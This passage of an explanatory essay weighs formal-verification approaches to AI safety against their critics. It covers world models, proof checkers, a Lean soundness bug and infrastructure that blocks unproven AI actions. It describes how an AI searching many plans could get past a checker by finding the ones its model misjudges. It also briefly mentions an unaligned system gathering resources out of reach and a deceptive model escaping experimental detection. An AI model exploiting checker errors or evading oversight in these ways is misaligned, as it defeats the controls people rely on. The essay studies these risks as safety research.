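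LawZero has also produced a formal safety case for a system that would monitor other models and block them where necessary, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). Such a case can be convincing without being a machine-checkable certificate. The announcement of the new funding describes the guardrail as something Scientist AI is expected to provide, so it is evidence of official confidence in the approach but not yet of a working safeguard.

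### What happened to scale and specification

Checking proposals removes one part of the scale problem. A gatekeeper can reject a dangerous plan from a trillion-parameter network without analysing its parameters. This only works when there is time to check each proposal. A controller that adjusts a drone's rotors hundreds of times a second may have to be verified in advance, and then its size matters as much as before.

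Much of the remaining difficulty shifts to the world model. If each step of a plan can turn out in three ways, ten steps have 59,049 possible histories and 30 steps have about 200 trillion. Combining histories that lead to the same state helps, as it did on the 16-square frozen lake, but a plant with 50 valves, each open or shut, has about 10¹⁵ states. A suitable certificate can make listing them unnecessary, as V did for the crane, if one exists and somebody finds it.

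Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may still be much simpler than the system it helps to check, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. They say that whether this holds in other domains is an empirical question. Chess is a favourable case because its rules cover everything that can happen on the board. The definition of a programming language plays a similar role for software, which helps explain why verification is easier in cybersecurity, the area ARIA has moved to.

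The specification problem has become much easier for physical systems. "The car does not hit anyone" is a condition on positions and speeds in the world model, so developers don't have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can do. Dalrymple and colleagues cite earlier work by their co-author Sanjit Seshia showing that developers can often specify the safety of a whole vehicle even when they can't specify what its camera software should do. The car still has to detect the pedestrian, so the world model must include the ways the car's sensors can fail.

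The problem mostly remains for a text assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because advice can do harm in many ways. A rule against advice the assistant believes to be harmful would need a reliable method of reading its beliefs. They would allow a learned network to represent a concept such as harm, but a proof would then cover only that network's outputs, as with the classifier C in the poisoning example. They also warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

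Treating people's behaviour as Knightian uncertainty doesn't help here either. It works for the car, which can slow down enough to stop for any pedestrian. But if an assistant's world model allowed readers to do anything with what they read, the checker would have to reject almost every useful answer, including advice on sharpening a kitchen knife, because some reader could misuse it. To approve such answers, the checker needs a model of what readers are likely to do.

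## Does a proof about a world model carry over to the world?

A proof about a world model carries over only as far as the model is accurate. The checker approved the ten-step plan for the pumping station because the model put the risk of contamination at no more than 0.4% per step, or 3.9% in total. If the true risk is 0.8% per step, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰ = 7.7%.

The plan then exceeds the 5% limit even though the proof is correct. The proof shows only that the total risk stays below 5% if no step has a risk above 0.4%.

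Andrew Dickson (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argue that for the AI risks that matter most, nobody can establish that a world model matches the world closely enough for a proof to carry over. They are responding to strong claims. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls its approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) wanted the laws of physics to make harm impossible.

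### Symbols and machines

Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, and a physical system may not behave like the symbols that represent it. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the descent, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

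Hatfield-Dodds says that using a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather developers worked on the threats directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute a written figure, such as 0.4%, but not an unstated assumption. However, making assumptions explicit does not show that any particular model is accurate enough.

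Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a checker needs to bound the results of every plan it might approve. The dangerous system's knowledge might also exist only in weights that nobody can interpret.

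Dickson also argues that even a perfect proof about a design does not show that the physical machine matches it, since the machine could have manufacturing defects or a hidden back door. The user of a chatbot on a remote server cannot tell whether the proof describes the system that is answering. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections. Omohundro's partial answer is hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, so a machine that someone had opened could no longer sign messages to identify itself. Such hardware would not reveal a fault that was already present when the keys were installed.

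### Do the sciences supply the rules?

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws are complete for everyday conditions, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together predict the result of every experiment outside extreme environments such as black holes. Engineering disciplines also have their own formal models. Other participants in the discussion objected that nobody derives the behaviour of ordinary materials from these laws alone. Engineers use approximations suited to one application and often rely on measurements to choose them.

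A checker would therefore need more than a complete set of physical laws. The world model of the pumping station must also include how often a 30-year-old valve leaks, which an engineer finds out by testing valves.

Biology is the hardest case the critics discuss. Hatfield-Dodds describes a proposal to require machines that make DNA to verify that their products are safe for humans. He says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. By his account, the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown, and researchers only recently discovered RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known purpose. Dickson compares the task with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and one year is about 26,000 times as long as that simulation.

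The narrower proposal for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens avoids most of this, because such a machine could compare each order with a list, without simulating people. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, but the machine would still block the listed ones. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. That system would need a model of how molecules cause disease, so the biological objection fully applies to it.

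### Measuring the starting point

Predicting what a system will do requires measuring its current state, even with a complete set of rules. Dickson considers such measurements unrealistic for most AI threats. Google scientists spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data and still needed correction by hand. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

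Omohundro pointed out that a proof does not have to simulate the system from an exact starting point. He gave the example of a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant if nothing pushes it and there is no friction. Suppose that the weight is 1 kilogram, the spring's stiffness is 4 newtons per metre, and the weight starts within 0.3 metres of its resting position at no more than 0.8 metres per second. Its energy is then at most

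½ × 4 × 0.3² + ½ × 1 × 0.8² = 0.5 joules.

Stretching the spring by 0.5 metres takes all of this energy, so the weight never moves further than that. The bound holds at all times, even though nobody measured the starting position exactly. If the stiffness is known only to lie between 3 and 4, the bound rises to 0.55 metres. A conservative model handles such uncertainty by covering every value the measurements allow.

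The method depends on finding a suitable quantity to track, as with the crane's certificate. Nobody has found one for a human brain or an economy. Omohundro accepts that intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail, and instead proposes proving that they stay within set limits.

### When something searches for the model's errors

The spring's bound also fails if someone pushes the weight. An adversary can break a model's assumptions on purpose, sometimes at a level of physics that the model leaves out. One example Omohundro discusses is Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly accesses certain rows of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what was stored in it, so the attack can make a formally correct program fail. Omohundro concludes that formal models must also include the ways their assumptions can fail.

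An AI system that proposes plans can have a similar effect without any hostile intent. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, each with a true risk of 7.7%, and the world model underestimates the risk of only ten of them. The checker correctly rejects the other 990. If the AI system keeps searching until a plan passes, the approved plan will be one of the ten that the model misjudged, even though the model is right about 99% of the plans.

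Dalrymple and colleagues allow for model error at each step, but an error rate measured on ordinary plans may be far too low for plans that a powerful search has selected.

### What evidence could bound the error?

The true risk at the pumping station could be 0.8% if the model wrongly treats two related events as independent. A step contaminates the water only if the pressure reverses while a valve is leaking. Engineers find that the pressure reverses in 5% of steps and that a valve leaks in 8%. The model multiplies these figures, which gives 0.4%. But reversed pressure strains the old valves, so a valve leaks in 16% of the steps in which the pressure reverses. The true risk is 5% of 16%, or 0.8%.

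The engineers could look for the error by running the whole procedure many times. They would need about 585 steps without a contamination to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per step is low enough for the 5% limit. Each failure would pollute somebody's water. This method is useless for catastrophes, because the test itself could cause one.

Testing the assumption is much easier. The engineers can put 200 valves on a bench under reversed pressure, and they should see about 16 leaks if the model is right and about 32 if it is wrong. These results are easy to tell apart, and the test doesn't contaminate anyone's water. But somebody first has to suspect that pressure affects the valves. A written world model helps because a reviewer can see that it multiplies the two rates and ask why.

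The engineers could also drop the independence assumption. The pressure reverses in only 5% of steps, so the risk per step can't exceed 5%, however the two events are related. This bound is safe, but it would rule out the plan.

Monitoring with a backup, as in Safeguarded AI, could also help. A sensor might detect falling pressure and pause the work in time. If this prevented three quarters of the contaminations that the model failed to predict, the risk per step would fall from 0.8% to 0.5%.

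| Case | Risk per step | Risk of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model that assumes independence | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| True risk | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| True risk with the monitor | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Model that allows any dependence | up to 5% | up to 40% |

The monitored plan just meets the limit, but the three-quarters figure needs its own evidence, and monitoring works only if the warning comes before the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest shortening the period each proof covers. The checker might approve two steps, then use new measurements to check the next two, so an early error has less time to grow.

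Test results can also go out of date because the AI system itself changes its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without help. If other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the earlier record no longer reflects current road conditions.

### Cheaper proofs

Goldhaber and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe AI* (2024) that AI would soon remove the main obstacle to formal methods, the need for skilled labour. They reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years.

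That forecast has held up well. Tegmark (2025) reported results on "vericoding" in a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*. In vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a programming language with built-in verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof). On a related task, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

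In 2026, AI systems also completed much larger projects. One is lean-zip, a file-compression library with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any input below one gigabyte returns the original. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (chihchengliang, 2026) reports that the Lean developer Kim Morrison built it with the coding agent Claude Code in about two months and 660 sessions.

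Research mathematics moved even faster. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten Lean proofs left no steps unproved. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its ordinary prices for a comparable model, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

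On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

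Readers still have to check the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Lean would reject a derivation with a sign error, so wider formalisation should catch such mistakes. Formalisation need not take long, either. OpenAI said it took 88 hours to find the argument for its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and check it.

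### Stating the right theorem

An easily produced proof is valuable only if it proves something people need. The round-trip theorem for lean-zip would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged instead of compressing it. The commentator mvidmar notes that in mathematics, a checker cannot determine whether a formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, so people have to read the statement. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, likewise found that much of the work in Lean consists of choosing abstractions, analysing requirements and rewriting definitions.

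Verified software is a good test of how far a proof carries over, because a computer is much simpler to model than a pumping station. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes setting an AI agent to attack lean-zip. After more than 105 million trial runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the application code, an excellent result for this type of software, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

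The first bug was in a part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had written theorems about. If a 156-byte file listed its contents as several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The second was in the Lean runtime, the code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store a block of data, the runtime reserves the requested number of bytes plus 24. If a program requests 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes but allows the program to write far more. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked correctly, so they could not rule out this error. It is the same type of error as the one with the pumping station's valves, in a system that people designed and whose code anyone can read.

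A proof checker can have such faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short false proof that Lean accepted. Lean's logical definition of one text operation returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Lean's core was sound, because the false proof relied on an optional rule that trusts the compiler. Lean lists that rule among the proof's assumptions, so a user who checked the list would have seen that the proof depended on it. The developers removed the mismatch within five days.

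Software faults like these are often easy to repair once someone finds them, but better models of the physical world require experiments, which faster proofs do not replace. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proving, but expected much less help with modelling and specification. He argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on the relevant physics and biology, and that AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts. This may underestimate what a very large number of cheap AI experts could do. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidate specifications conflict. An AI reviewer might well suggest that reversed pressure strains the valves, but someone would still have to test the valves physically.

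The two sides have a bet that concerns this gap. The project list in *Provably Safe AI* includes a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from one of Dalrymple's co-authors that nobody would both verify such a design and manufacture at least three copies by the end of 2026. If someone did, experts would have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. The co-author later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started. The bet breaks even if that chance is about 9%.

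Even the lock has a specification problem. Participants in the discussion asked whether "picking" should include using a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable teeth. Omohundro wanted designs that resist such a device too, and suggested separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker can't learn anything by feeling the mechanism. An answer like this is possible because a lock has few moving parts and one purpose.

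### Would anyone accept the restrictions?

Hatfield-Dodds also considers the approach uncompetitive. If AI systems write verified programs instead of acting themselves, he expects those programs to do worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He is happy to use the programs where they work, but someone would still have to deal with the risks of everything else. He adds that a user can easily turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, requesting the answer as commands for a robot, and repeating the exchange in a loop.

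Omohundro would have the infrastructure enforce the requirement. Power stations, laboratories and data centres would reject any instruction that an AI system, whether tool or agent, sent without a valid proof. In his view, an AI system that can't supply a proof should not act in a dangerous setting. This protects only the infrastructure that adopts the rule. Omohundro acknowledged that an unaligned system hiding elsewhere and gathering its own resources could be a huge problem.

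Another critic, commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, called the requirement near certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it covered every potentially dangerous application. Cheaper proofs weaken one part of this objection, and Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers can reuse specifications and verification methods, so each new system should cost less to check than the last. But a cautious checker also puts a company at a disadvantage by forbidding some actions. In the pumping example, the model that allows any dependence rejects the plan even if the proof costs nothing. A rival company that assumes independence restores the water sooner but underestimates the risk by half.

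### Where the two sides agree

Both sides support formal verification of software. Dickson expects it to protect the code that runs power plants and water treatment works, and to help cars check their own approximate models of the road. Hatfield-Dodds declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but he strongly supports the research as one part of a portfolio. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe it that way, and they argue that verified sensors, remote kill switches and secure computers would be useful even if their most ambitious proposals failed. For hardware and bounded control tasks, the two sides mostly disagree about how strong a guarantee engineers can honestly claim, and tests like the one on the valves can narrow that disagreement.

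The disagreement is much deeper about AI systems that act freely among people. Hatfield-Dodds asks what a world model and a specification could look like for a biology laboratory, where the checker must block unsafe outcomes without blocking research that protects against pandemics. Dickson asks the same about a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. Its developers can't know whether a reader will keep a reply, post it online or put it in a political speech, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. As with the advice on sharpening a knife, a model that accounted for every possible use would rule out most replies.

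Hatfield-Dodds would seek high assurance for such systems by extending current techniques, using both experiments and formal verification wherever each works in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that experiments cannot easily rule out a deceptive model.
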